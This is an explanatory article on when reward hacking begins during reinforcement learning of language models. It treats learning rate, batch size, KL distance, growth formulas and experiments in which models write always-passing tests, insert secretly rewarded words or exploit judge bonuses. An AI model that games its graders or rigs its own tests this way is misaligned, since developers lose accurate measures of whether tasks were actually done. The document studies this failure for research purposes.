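# How Learning Rate, Batch Size and Training Length Affect When Reward Hacking Begins

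## What is the onset of reward hacking, and how is it measured?

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a model earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. During training, the model answers, a grader scores the answer, and an optimizer changes the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. For a language model, the grader may be a reward model (a second network that has learned from human comparisons which answers people prefer) or an automatic check such as a suite of software tests. Neither measures exactly what the developers want, so the score is only a proxy reward. For example, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained models on programming problems from the LeetCode website with a grader that also accepted any solution that passed a test function the model wrote itself. A model could therefore get a wrong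 solution accepted by writing a test that always passes. A kind of answer like this, which earns a high proxy reward without doing the task, is called an exploit.

The proxy reward rises whether the model is improving or hacking. Researchers can tell the two apart with a second measure, the gold reward, which represents what the developers want and is used to evaluate the model, not to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model as the gold standard and trained against smaller ones. The gold reward first rose and later fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. This pattern is called overoptimization. Lambert, in *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, distinguishes it from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model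 does get better at the proxy, even on new examples, but the proxy no longer matches the goal.

The onset of reward hacking is the point in training when it begins. Measuring it requires a criterion for when hacking has begun and a unit of training progress, and each can be defined in more than one way. The unit may be the number of weight updates, the number of answers the model has produced, or the model's distance from its starting point. Whether a larger batch leads to earlier hacking can depend on the unit.

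### One training step

Wolfe's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)* describes much the same training loop for both kinds of grader. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the model samples one or more answers, called rollouts, to each. The grader scores every rollout, the trainer compares each score with a baseline, and the optimizer adjusts the weights to make rollouts above the baseline more probable and rollouts below it less probable. The next step repeats this with new prompts and the updated model.

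Suppose the model samples eight rollouts for one programming problem, and the grader scores two of them 1 and the other six 0. The mean is 0.25, so the optimizer reinforces the two passing rollouts because they score above it. If one is a genuine solution and the other an exploit, the optimizer reinforces both equally, since the score doesn't depend on how the model passed. If all eight had the same score, none would be above or below the mean, and the problem would add nothing to the learning signal.

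The two most widely used algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a value model, a separate network that predicts the score. PPO also clips its objective, so once a rollout's probability has changed by more than a set ratio since the rollout was sampled, moving it further does not increase the objective.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) replaces the value model with the mean score of a group of rollouts for the same prompt. A rollout with score $r_i$ receives the weight $(r_i - \bar{r})/s_r$, where $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). In the example above, the weight is about +1.7 for the passing rollouts and −0.6 for the others. Wolfe notes that PPO is usually used with learned reward models and GRPO with rule-based checks, though either algorithm works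 with either grader.

### The settings

In each update, the optimizer changes the model's weights, and the learning rate scales the size of that change. Trainers often vary the learning rate over a run according to a schedule. In their default runs, Deng and colleagues raised it over ten warm-up steps to a peak of 7 × 10⁻⁵, then lowered it along a cosine curve. Under such a schedule, the learning rate at a given step depends on the planned length of the run. If the cosine falls to zero, and ignoring warm-up, doubling a run from 200 to 400 steps raises the learning rate at step 100 from 50% to 85% of its peak. The cumulative learning rate, which is the sum of the learning rates of all updates so far, accounts for this difference.

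The optimizer is usually Adam or AdamW. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average of recent gradients (the gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would improve the objective) and divides it by the square root of a running average of their squares. Multiplying the whole objective by ten multiplies both quantities by ten, so the step stays the same. Gao and colleagues relied on this when they rescaled their rewards after the experiments. With Adam, the learning rate therefore mostly sets the size of a step. Over many steps, updates add up when the gradients keep pointing the same way and partly cancel when the gradients are full of sampling noise. This is one way batch size could affect the speed of change.

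Many of the smaller experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. The same learning rate changes the model by a different amount with LoRA than when training all the weights, so learning rates from the two kinds of runs can't be compared directly.

Group size is the number of rollouts for the same prompt. Deng and colleagues by default drew 16 prompts per step and 16 rollouts for each, for a total of 256. Batch size is the number of rollouts used for one update, so it is 256 here only if the trainer makes a single update per step. If the trainer instead splits the rollouts into four equal parts and updates after each one, the batch size is 64. The number of updates per step also affects how much PPO's clipping does. Clipping often does little with one gradient step per batch, according to the publisher Manning's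 summary of a chapter on these algorithms. This makes sense because the model is still the one that produced the rollouts, so their probabilities have not changed yet.

### KL distance

Counting updates or rollouts shows how much training a model has had. How much the model has changed is a separate matter, and the usual measure of it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the current model $\pi$ from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$, or KL distance for short:

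$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt, and the result is then averaged over prompts. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is natural. Real models have too many possible answers to compute the sum, so researchers sample answers from the current model and average the logarithm of the ratio.

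Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, an honest solution and an exploit, and the starting model gives the exploit 1% of the time. Once training has raised that rate to 50%, the KL distance from the starting model is 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.01) + 0.5 × ln(0.50/0.99), or 1.96 − 0.34 = 1.61 nats. The distance is only 0.004 nats at 2%, when the exploit rate has already doubled, and 4.50 nats at 99%. Reaching 50% takes a larger distance if the exploit starts out rarer, for example 6.2 nats if the starting model gives it once in a million answers. In a real run, the KL distance also includes every harmless change in wording, length and style, which can easily hide the early growth of an exploit.

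Trainers often subtract a KL penalty, which is a multiple of the KL distance, from the reward to keep the model near its starting point. The size of this penalty can also differ between runs.

### Rival criteria

When a gold reward is available, the natural choice for onset is the training step where it peaks, because further training does harm. However, a peak can't be recognized until the reward has started to decline, and the curve is flat near the top, so a little measurement noise can shift the apparent peak by many steps.

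Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. This is easy to identify but late, since by then the exploit is the model's most common behaviour or close to it. A researcher who wants an earlier warning might set the threshold at 2%, but that measure is more vulnerable to noise. With 256 rollouts per step, six hacks are enough to cross it, and a model with a true hack rate of 1% will produce six or more in about one step out of twenty, even if the rollouts are independent.

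The invented run below, measured every 20 steps, shows how far apart these dates can be. Each rollout hacks, solves the task honestly, or fails, and the first two kinds pass the tests.

| Step | Hacks | Solves the task (gold reward) | Accepted by the tests (proxy reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% |
| 20 | 0.2% | 25% | 25% |
| 40 | 0.8% | 31% | 32% |
| 60 | 3% | 36% | 39% |
| 80 | 14% | 40% | 54% |
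| 100 | 53% | 27% | 80% |
| 120 | 88% | 8% | 96% |

Hacking exceeds 2% at step 60, the gold reward peaks at step 80, and half of the rollouts hack at step 100. The proxy reward rises throughout, so it can't be used to identify the onset. If two laboratories reported identical runs, one using the 2% threshold and the other using 50%, a reader might attribute the 40-step difference to their learning rates. A change of settings can also shift the onset under one definition but not another. For example, a steeper climb from 3% to 53%, with the earlier steps unaffected, would make the 50% onset earlier without changing the 2% onset.

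In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of criterion changes the measured onset in real runs. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by GRPO against a language-model judge, and added 0.5 to the judge's score whenever an answer showed a chosen feature, such as praise of itself. They also recorded the score without the bonus. After smoothing both signals over five steps, they defined onset as the first step at which the average gap between the two scores reached a threshold (0.08, 0.10 or 0.12) and the feature appeared in a minimum share of the highest-scoring answers (15, 20, 25 or 30%). Under the twelve resulting criteria, onset fell between steps 91 and 95 for a run on health questions with a bonus for particular words, but between steps 301 and 443 for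 a run on instruction-following with a bonus for a rigid layout.

The measured onset depends on how a hack is defined as well as on the threshold. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack if the model wrote a rigged test, even when its solution is also correct, so hacking could in principle reach 50% with no fall in the gold reward. Onset also depends on whether the hack rate is calculated over all answers or only those the grader accepted. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a small experiment with 320 rollouts per run, the grader accepted 69.5% of answers before GRPO began. Hacks made up 56% of those accepted answers, or about 39% of all answers. With a 50% threshold, onset would therefore come before the first update if only accepted answers were counted, but later, during training, if all answers were counted.

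### Gradual decline and sudden spread

The term "reward hacking" covers two different processes. When a model is trained against a learned reward model, its answers drift. They may grow longer or more confident in tone, and they gradually leave the range in which the reward model's scores are reliable. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to this drift. No single rollout marks the change, so the only obvious point to call the onset is the peak of the average gold reward. An exploit such as a rigged test is discrete, so one can count the rollouts that contain it, and their share can go from rare to a majority within tens of steps. When an exploit spreads that fast, every threshold for the share gives nearly the same onset. Lambert treats the exploitation of graders and test harnesses as today's form of the older problem, which seems right as to the cause, but the two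 processes need different measures of onset.

Onset can be sharp or slow even with the same kind of grader. Wang and colleagues used a language-model judge in all their runs and found both. In the slow run, which gave a bonus for layout, the share of the highest-scoring answers with that layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%. They attribute this to the model's difficulty producing the layout. When asked directly for it, the model succeeded in 66% of trials, compared with 95 to 100% for the other features.

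### Runs that end too soon, and runs that disagree

In two of the eight combinations of task and bonus that Wang and colleagues tried, no hacking appeared before training stopped. They suspect that the model needed many more steps to find the feature. In survival statistics, such a run is called censored, because its onset, if it has one, is known only to come after the last step. Deng and colleagues record the length of a censored run as its onset, so a recorded onset of 200 in a 200-step run could mean that hacking would have begun at step 201, at step 2,000 or never. This makes the average onset too low, but it doesn't affect the median as long as fewer than half of the runs are censored. One of the eight test recipes used by Deng and colleagues, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, has a forecasting error of exactly zero, both for their simulator and for a forecast from real runs. The most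 likely reason is that every run ended before onset and was given the same number, in which case we can't tell from this recipe how late hacking would have begun.

A run may show no hacking because the agent has learned too little to do anything, including hack. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which does not concern language models, makes this point about its own results. Its runs lasted 768 to 3,072 PPO steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

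Onset also varies between runs with identical settings. The random seed determines which rollouts the model samples, so an exploit that appears early in one run may appear late in another. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* reports that its software can give different results even with the same seed. Deng and colleagues ran each of their eight test recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 24% on average. A difference of that size between single runs at two learning rates is therefore weak evidence that learning rate affects onset.

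### Converting steps into samples

In LeetCode runs with Qwen3-4B at 256 rollouts per training step, hacking appeared after about 80 to 100 steps, or roughly 20,000 to 26,000 rollouts. At 16 rollouts per prompt, the model had worked on 1,280 to 1,600 prompts by then, which is about 1.3 to 1.6 passes through the 992 training problems. The trainer made one update per step, so onset came after 80 to 100 updates. If it had split each step into four updates, the same steps would have contained 320 to 400 updates but the same number of rollouts.

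Within a single run, the onset of reward hacking can be given interchangeably in updates, samples or KL distance. The number of samples is a fixed multiple of the number of updates, and KL distance rises with both. Gao and colleagues found that it grew roughly with the square of the step count when they applied no KL penalty. At 256 samples per update, an onset at step 90 is also an onset at 23,040 samples and at whatever KL distance the model had reached by then. A single run therefore can't show which of the three, if any, determines the timing.

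Only a change of settings can show whether onset follows the number of updates or the number of samples. Suppose the trainer doubles the rollouts to 512 per step and keeps one update per step. If onset follows updates, hacking will again appear after 80 to 100 steps, which is now 40,960 to 51,200 samples. If it follows samples, hacking will appear after 40 to 50 steps. How the trainer doubles the rollouts also matters, because drawing 32 per prompt changes the group used to compute each baseline, while drawing 32 prompts does not. Changing the learning rate cannot distinguish updates from samples, because it leaves their ratio unchanged. It can test whether either count is enough by itself to predict onset, or whether onset depends on how far the model has moved.

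## How does training turn a rare exploit into a common one?

Each update favours answers that score above average, so a high-scoring exploit becomes more common. The model then produces more examples of it for the next update to reinforce. How quickly the exploit spreads depends on how rare it was at the start, how much higher it scores than the other answers, and how the algorithm turns scores into weight changes. For a model with only two or three possible answers, a short calculation is enough to work all of this out.

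### An example with three answers

Suppose a model can answer a prompt with a failure, an honest solution or an exploit, and starts out giving them with probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001. Their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Their gold rewards are 0, 1 and −1, so the exploit earns the most but does harm. Each update multiplies every probability by exp(learning rate × proxy reward) and then rescales the three so that they sum to 1. With a learning rate of $\eta$, the probability of answer $i$ after $t$ updates is

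$$p_i(t) = \frac{p_i(0)\,e^{\eta t r_i}}{\sum_j p_j(0)\,e^{\eta t r_j}}$$

where $r_i$ is its proxy reward. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive this multiplicative update from a simple goal: at each update, maximize the average reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL distance from the model as it was just before. Real optimizers only approximate it, but it is the easiest rule to follow.

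| Learning rate × steps | Steps at 0.05 | Steps at 0.01 | Failure | Honest | Exploit | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 100 | 76.5% | 22.9% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 40 | 200 | 53.4% | 43.4% | 3.2% | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 2.84 | 57 | 284 | 31.1% | 58.7% | 10.2% | 0.79 | 0.49 | 1.18 |
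| 4 | 80 | 400 | 9.7% | 58.2% | 32.1% | 1.22 | 0.26 | 2.67 |
| 4.68 | 94 | 468 | 3.9% | 46.1% | 50.0% | 1.46 | −0.04 | 3.69 |
| 6 | 120 | 600 | 0.4% | 19.6% | 79.9% | 1.79 | −0.60 | 5.45 |

Honest solutions account for most of the early improvement because they start out 99 times as common as the exploit. But the ratio of exploits to honest solutions rises by a factor of $e^{\eta}$ with each update, so the two become equally common when $\eta t$ reaches ln 99, or about 4.6. The gold reward peaks well before that, at $\eta t = 2.84$, when only one answer in ten is an exploit. The share of honest solutions keeps rising until $\eta t = 3.40$, when the average proxy reward reaches 1, the reward for an honest solution. After that, honest solutions score below average, so training makes them rarer.

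The timing of the gold peak also depends on how much harm the exploit does. If the exploit's gold reward were 0 instead of −1, the overall gold reward would equal the share of honest solutions. With identical training, it would then peak at 3.40, which at the higher learning rate is step 68 instead of step 57.

Cutting the learning rate from 0.05 to 0.01 delays the gold peak from step 57 to step 284, and the 50% onset from step 94 to step 468. The KL distance is the same at both rates, 1.18 nats at the gold peak and 3.69 nats at the 50% onset, because the lower rate takes the model through the same series of probabilities five times as slowly. The gold reward also peaks at 0.49 in both cases, so the delay does not improve performance. If the learning rate varied over the run, the cumulative learning rate would replace $\eta t$. These results are not evidence about real training, because the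 example assumes that the learning rate affects only the speed. The example also leaves out batch size, since the update uses exact probabilities instead of a sample of rollouts.

### How long a rare exploit takes to reach 50%

A rare exploit grows faster at first under the multiplicative update than under ordinary training. To compare them, suppose there are only two possible answers, an ordinary one and an exploit whose reward is $D$ higher. Let $p$ be the exploit's starting probability and $q$ its current probability.

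A multiplicative update multiplies the odds of the exploit, $q/(1-q)$, by $e^{\eta D}$. The exploit reaches 50% when the odds reach 1, after

$$t = \frac{\ln\frac{1-p}{p}}{\eta D}$$

updates. Under this logarithmic rule, every doubling of a rare exploit takes about the same number of updates.

Policy-gradient training works on logits, the raw scores that a softmax function turns into probabilities. If each answer has its own logit, the gradient of the average reward is $q(1-q)D$ for the exploit's logit and the negative of that for the other. One update then raises the logarithm of the odds by $2\eta D q(1-q)$, whereas the multiplicative update raises it by $\eta D$. The extra factor of $q$ arises because the model learns from an answer only as often as it gives it. If the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, $q$ grows at the rate $2\eta D q^2(1-q)^2$, and solving for the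 time to 50% gives

$$t = \frac{1}{2\eta D}\left[\frac{1}{p} - \frac{1}{1-p} + 2\ln\frac{1-p}{p}\right] \approx \frac{1}{2\eta D p}.$$

An exploit that is ten times rarer therefore takes about ten times as long. This is the inverse rule.

GRPO divides the rewards by the group's standard deviation, which here is $D\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ for a large group. The division matters most when one answer is rare. In the derivation given in *SPPO* (2026), a success with probability $q$ receives a weight of $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, or about 32 at a probability of 0.1%, while each failure receives only −0.03. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove the general point for pass/fail rewards. The update for a prompt points from the failing answers towards the passing ones, and its size scales with the standard deviation under GRPO but with the square of the standard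 deviation if the trainer leaves out the division. In the two-answer case, the logarithm of the odds then rises by $2\eta\sqrt{q(1-q)}$ per update, and the time to 50% is

$$t = \frac{1-2p}{\eta\sqrt{p(1-p)}} \approx \frac{1}{\eta\sqrt{p}}.$$

Rad and colleagues obtain the same curve for a model with a single logit, but it takes twice as long because only one logit moves. This square-root rule does not depend on the reward difference $D$, because when nothing else distinguishes the answers in a group, dividing by the standard deviation scales a small advantage up to the same size as a large one.

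The table gives the number of updates to 50% for a learning rate of 0.1 and a reward difference of 1.

| Starting probability | Logarithmic rule | Square-root rule | Inverse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 27 | 66 |
| 1% | 46 | 98 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 69 | 316 | 5,064 |
| 0.01% | 92 | 1,000 | 50,087 |

The choice of rule makes little practical difference when an exploit is already fairly common, but for a rare exploit it determines whether removing most of the exploits from the starting model is worthwhile. Making the exploit ten times rarer in that model adds 23 updates of safe training under the logarithmic rule, triples the length of safe training under the square-root rule, and multiplies it by ten under the inverse rule. All three rules contain the factor $1/\eta$, so halving the learning rate doubles the number of updates in each.

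Hacking also looks more sudden under the inverse rule than under the square-root rule. An exploit that starts at 0.1% spends about half of the time to onset reaching 0.2% under the inverse rule, and a little under a third under the square-root rule. A chart of the hack rate would therefore look flat for most of the run and then climb steeply. Rad and colleagues find that under GRPO the change per step is largest when the two kinds of answer are equally common.

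### What the rules leave out

These formulas assume exact gradients, a separate logit for each answer, a single prompt and no Adam, and each assumption can change the result. They leave out sampling noise, which matters for the effect of batch size, and the finite size of the group. Bay and Yearick calculate that for an answer with a probability of 5%, a group of eight delivers on average 54% of the update that a very large group would. For an answer much rarer than one per group, their formula reduces to roughly $q\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size, so the update is again proportional to $q$, as in the inverse rule. With groups of 16 and an exploit at 0.1%, the update is about an eighth of what it would be under the square-root rule. GRPO therefore follows the square-root rule only once the exploit turns up in most groups.

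Adam has the opposite effect, because it takes a full-sized step even when the gradient is small, as long as the gradient is steady. If the two logits were the only weights, Adam would raise the log-odds by a nearly constant amount per update, and the logarithmic rule would hold even without the multiplicative update. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt and every other behaviour, so the truth presumably lies somewhere between the rules.

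A penalty on the KL distance from the starting model can stop the exploit's growth. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses GRPO with such a penalty, assuming that training solves each iteration's optimization problem exactly. Under that assumption, the odds of a passing answer equal the starting odds times a factor that shrinks as the penalty gets stronger. If the process converges, a strong enough penalty can keep a rare exploit below 50% permanently.

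None of the rules applies to an answer with zero probability, because training has nothing to reinforce. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything, but a finite run may never sample a rare exploit. At 128 rollouts per step, a 100-step run has about a 1.3% chance of producing a one-in-a-million answer at least once, unless training makes it more likely in some other way.

### Hidden words

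Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026) reports the most direct test of the role of rarity, in a series of small experiments. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B Instruct for 100 steps with a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. It used the same settings throughout, so the experiments cannot show how these settings affect when reward hacking begins.

In the experiment on rarity, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and the trainer secretly rewarded any story that contained a particular word, which was different in each run. The word counts as an exploit because it has nothing to do with the request, and a program can check for it without judgement. There was no gold reward, so onset here means the step at which half the stories contained the word, whether or not they had become worse.

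The last two columns of the table are a rough check, not Prime Intellect's figures. They come from scaling the logarithmic rule and the short form of the square-root rule to match "forgotten" at 11 steps, then applying each rule to the rarer words.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps to 50% | Logarithmic rule | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 | – | – |
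| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 25 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 45 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 55 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 | 29 | 77 |

Rarer words took longer. The logarithmic rule fits "midnight" but predicts far too few steps for the other three. The square-root rule comes closer for those three, but it predicts too many steps for "midnight" and "copper" and too few for "Tuesday", which had reached 47.7% at step 100. The exact form of the rule gives 27, 51, 62 and 88 steps for the four rarer words, which is no better overall. The inverse rule is far off, predicting more than 200 steps for "copper".

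Prime Intellect describes the relationship as log-linear above about 1%, where each doubling of the starting share cuts three to five steps, and as flattening below that. In its table, however, the relationship appears to steepen at low shares. Each halving added about three steps between 7.81% and 1.56%, and at least 35 between 0.47% and 0.16%. Its explanation, that an early search phase dominates for rare words, fits this pattern well. In a batch of 128 stories, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps at first, so most early updates had nothing to reinforce.

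The comparison can't support much more than that, because each result appears to come from a single run. The starting shares are uncertain too. The percentages exactly match counts of 1, 2, 3, 10, 50 and 535 stories out of 640. If Prime Intellect did measure them on 640 stories, the 95% interval is 0.004% to 0.87% for a word that appeared once and 0.10% to 1.4% for a word that appeared three times. These intervals overlap, so the true order of the three rarest words could easily be different.

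The words also differ in how well they suit the story. Rewarding "Tuesday" changed the frequency of nine other tracked words by more than five percentage points. "Iron" rose by 20 points as the model switched to a more specific, adventurous kind of story. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest story can easily include a copper key or copper-coloured leaves. The model may therefore have been slow to learn "Tuesday" because it had to learn a new kind of story around the word, as well as because the word was rare.

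Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is rare enough to be safe. The theory implies this if training goes on long enough, but the experiment tested no word rarer than 0.16%, and even the word at that rate appeared in fewer than half of the stories when training stopped.

### Competition from the real task

In practice a model usually has a real task to learn while it is learning an exploit. Prime Intellect studied this with prompts that set checkable conditions, such as writing exactly five sentences, using no commas and starting each sentence with a different letter. The reward was a weighted average of the score on these conditions and a hidden bonus for the word "silver". All runs used the same prompts and bonus word, but they varied in how many conditions counted toward the score and how the trainer combined them.

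| Task score | How it behaved in training | Steps to 50% "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Full marks only for meeting every condition | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest condition counts | At its maximum from the start | 47 |
| Full marks for meeting any one condition | At its maximum from the start | 51 |
| Average over all conditions | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven conditions | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

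The exploit spread fastest where the task score could not improve, either because the task was too hard or because the score was already perfect, and slowest where the model could still make steady progress. Prime Intellect attributes this to each training step carrying a limited amount of learning signal, so that the share the task does not use goes to the exploit.

This limit comes from the rescaling in GRPO and Adam. A plain gradient doesn't have it, because the contributions from the task and the exploit add up. Suppose one answer in a group of eight contains the rewarded word and earns a bonus of 0.1. If all eight have the same task score, dividing by the standard deviation gives that answer a weight of 2.6, whatever the size of the bonus. If the task scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2, independently of the word, the average weight due to the bonus falls to about 0.4. Adam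 has a similar effect over time, since it takes full-sized steps even when the exploit supplies the only gradient left.

Other runs support this. When Prime Intellect added a condition that no word could contain the letter "v", hacking increased, even though the exploit word "silver" breaks that condition. Many ordinary words also contain a "v", so the condition made the task score harder to raise, which apparently mattered more than the penalty on the exploit.

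The researchers also tried adding instructions to the prompt. "Silver" took off at step 64 with no instruction, at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when it allowed the model to optimize for any scoring pattern. With a 3-billion-parameter model, it took off at step 66 with no instruction and step 53 with the ban on metals, but the model given permission did not hack within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals primes the model to produce "silver" despite the "do not". If so, the instruction raised the exploit's starting probability, which would make hacking begin earlier under any of the growth rules.

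Small differences between these runs mean little. The run with no added instruction seems to have the same set-up as the one that averages all conditions, yet hacking began rising sharply at step 64 in the first and step 58 in the second. The difference between 38 and 77 steps is less likely to be chance, but confirming it would take repeated runs.

In every run where the model hacked the reward, the variation of the hidden bonus inside groups peaked within two steps of take-off, when between 34% and 58% of answers contained "silver". This is largely because the variance of a yes/no feature with frequency $q$ is $q(1-q)$, which is greatest at 50%. The peak confirms that groups then contained answers both with and without the word, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

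### When the exploit pays no more than honesty

The growth rules assume that the exploit earns more than its rivals, but on the LeetCode problems that Deng and colleagues used, an honest solution can earn just as much. Code that compiles earns 0.5 points, and passing either the real tests or the model's own rigged test earns another 3, so both kinds of solution can earn the full 3.5. Under the multiplicative update, the ratio of exploits to honest solutions would then never change. If a problem started with 20% honest solutions and 0.1% exploits, exploits would make up about 0.5% of solutions once the failures were gone.

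Yet the exploit took over in many of these runs, and the analysis by Rad and colleagues offers a possible reason. Under GRPO, when several kinds of answer earn the same reward, the one that starts out most common eventually displaces the others. That is the honest solution on an easy problem, but it may well be the exploit on a problem the model can hardly ever solve. Because all problems share the same weights, a habit learned on the hard ones can spread to the rest. Deng and colleagues similarly note that correct answers to hard problems are rare and so compete only weakly with hacks. This may also partly explain their finding that the starting hack rate alone does not determine when hacking begins.

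Competition from other answers can hold back even an exploit that earns a higher reward. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) illustrates this with the plain gradient and three answers. When the best answer had a starting probability of 5% and the second-best had 1%, the model came close to the best answer within 100 iterations. With those two probabilities swapped, the model first moved towards the second-best answer and needed more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it.

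In the three-answer example at the start of this section, the exploit earns the highest proxy reward and the honest solution the second highest. With plain gradient updates instead of multiplicative ones, the exploit's share of answers would rise from 0.10% to about 0.17%, then fall to roughly 0.03% by the time 99% of answers were honest. By a rough calculation, the exploit would eventually take over, but only after thousands of times as many steps as with multiplicative updates. A model can therefore look stably honest for a very long time while the proxy reward still favours the exploit, though sampling noise or a new set of harder prompts could end that period much sooner.

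### Discovering a bias and making use of it

The hidden word was easy to isolate because a program could detect it. Wang and colleagues trained against a judge with a built-in bonus in an environment called CHERRL. They separate two aspects of an exploit, discoverability and exploitability. Discoverability is how soon the model finds the feature, which they measure by the onset. Exploitability is how fast the model exploits the feature after finding it.

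They relate discoverability to whether the feature tends to appear in successful answers, meaning those that score above 0.5 without the bonus. For the first 60 training steps, they compare the odds that a successful answer shows the feature with the odds that an unsuccessful one does. An odds ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
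|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health questions | Warm tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instruction-following | Rigid layout | 0.86 | 301 |
| Health questions | Praise of itself | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instruction-following | Praise of itself | 0.53 | 478 |

Features that accompany good work tended to take hold earlier. The rank correlation between the odds ratio and the onset is −0.83 across only six runs. Wang and colleagues propose that this happens because training on the real task reinforces such features along with the good answers. In the growth rules, this corresponds to a larger reward difference $D$, since the exploit earns its bonus plus any difference in quality.

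That effect seems too small to explain why some onsets came seven times later than others. An odds ratio of 0.53 would correspond, for example, to a success rate of 35% with the feature and 50% without it, a drop that would offset only a little of a 0.5 bonus. Some features were probably also more common than others at the start. Wang and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking in two runs to the rarity of the feature, but their odds ratio does not measure rarity.

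The rigid layout spread slowly, which suggested that how exploitable a feature is depends on how easily the model can produce it. In every other run with reward hacking, use of the feature rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after onset. Changing the bonus barely affected the spread of the rigid layout, which took about as long to go from 20% to 30% with a bonus of 0.3 or 1.0 as with the usual 0.5. The bonus mattered more for particular words on health questions, whose use took 29, 18 and 20 steps to rise from 20% to 60% with bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0.

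Larger bonuses also made onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to 91 to 70 for words on health questions and from step 316 to 301 to 262 for the layout. The square-root rule doesn't include the size of the reward, but it describes groups in which answers differ only by the exploit. Here the judge's ordinary scores also varied, so a larger bonus accounted for more of the variation in reward.

Some of the shift may be due to the definition of onset. If the thresholds stayed the same, the feature must appear in more than a quarter of all answers to reach the lowest score-gap threshold, 0.08, at a bonus of 0.3, but in only 8% at a bonus of 1.0. The other half of the criterion covers only answers with a total score of at least 0.99. A bonus of 1.0 puts every answer with the feature in that set, however poor it is otherwise, while a bonus of 0.3 admits only those that score at least 0.69 without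 the bonus. Counting the feature across all answers would show how much of the earlier onset is real.

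## Why do theorems about hackable rewards not say when hacking begins?

In the three-answer example, we could calculate when hacking began because we specified a starting model, a learning rate and a number of updates. The best-known theorems about reward hacking include none of these. They are about policies. A policy is a complete way of behaving, which for a language model means the probability of every possible answer to every prompt. Each theorem covers a whole set of policies, whether or not training would produce them.

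### The definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average rewards that a policy $\pi$ earns under them. The pair is hackable on a policy set $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

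Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the first reward and lowers the second. If the set contains no such policies, the pair is unhackable, and no switch that raises the proxy reward can lower the gold reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because the kitchen is never worth more than either room the proxy counts. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values twice as much.

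Whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies the robot may use. Suppose the robot can also act at random. Switching from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time and otherwise doing nothing raises the two-room proxy from 0 to 0.5 and lowers the owner's reward from 1 to 0.5. The proxy is therefore hackable, although it was unhackable when the robot could only make one of eight fixed choices of rooms.

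### Open sets and finite sets

The random robot is an example of a general theorem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are hackable on it unless one is constant or both rank all the policies identically. A set is open if any sufficiently small change to the probabilities of a policy in the set gives another policy in the set.

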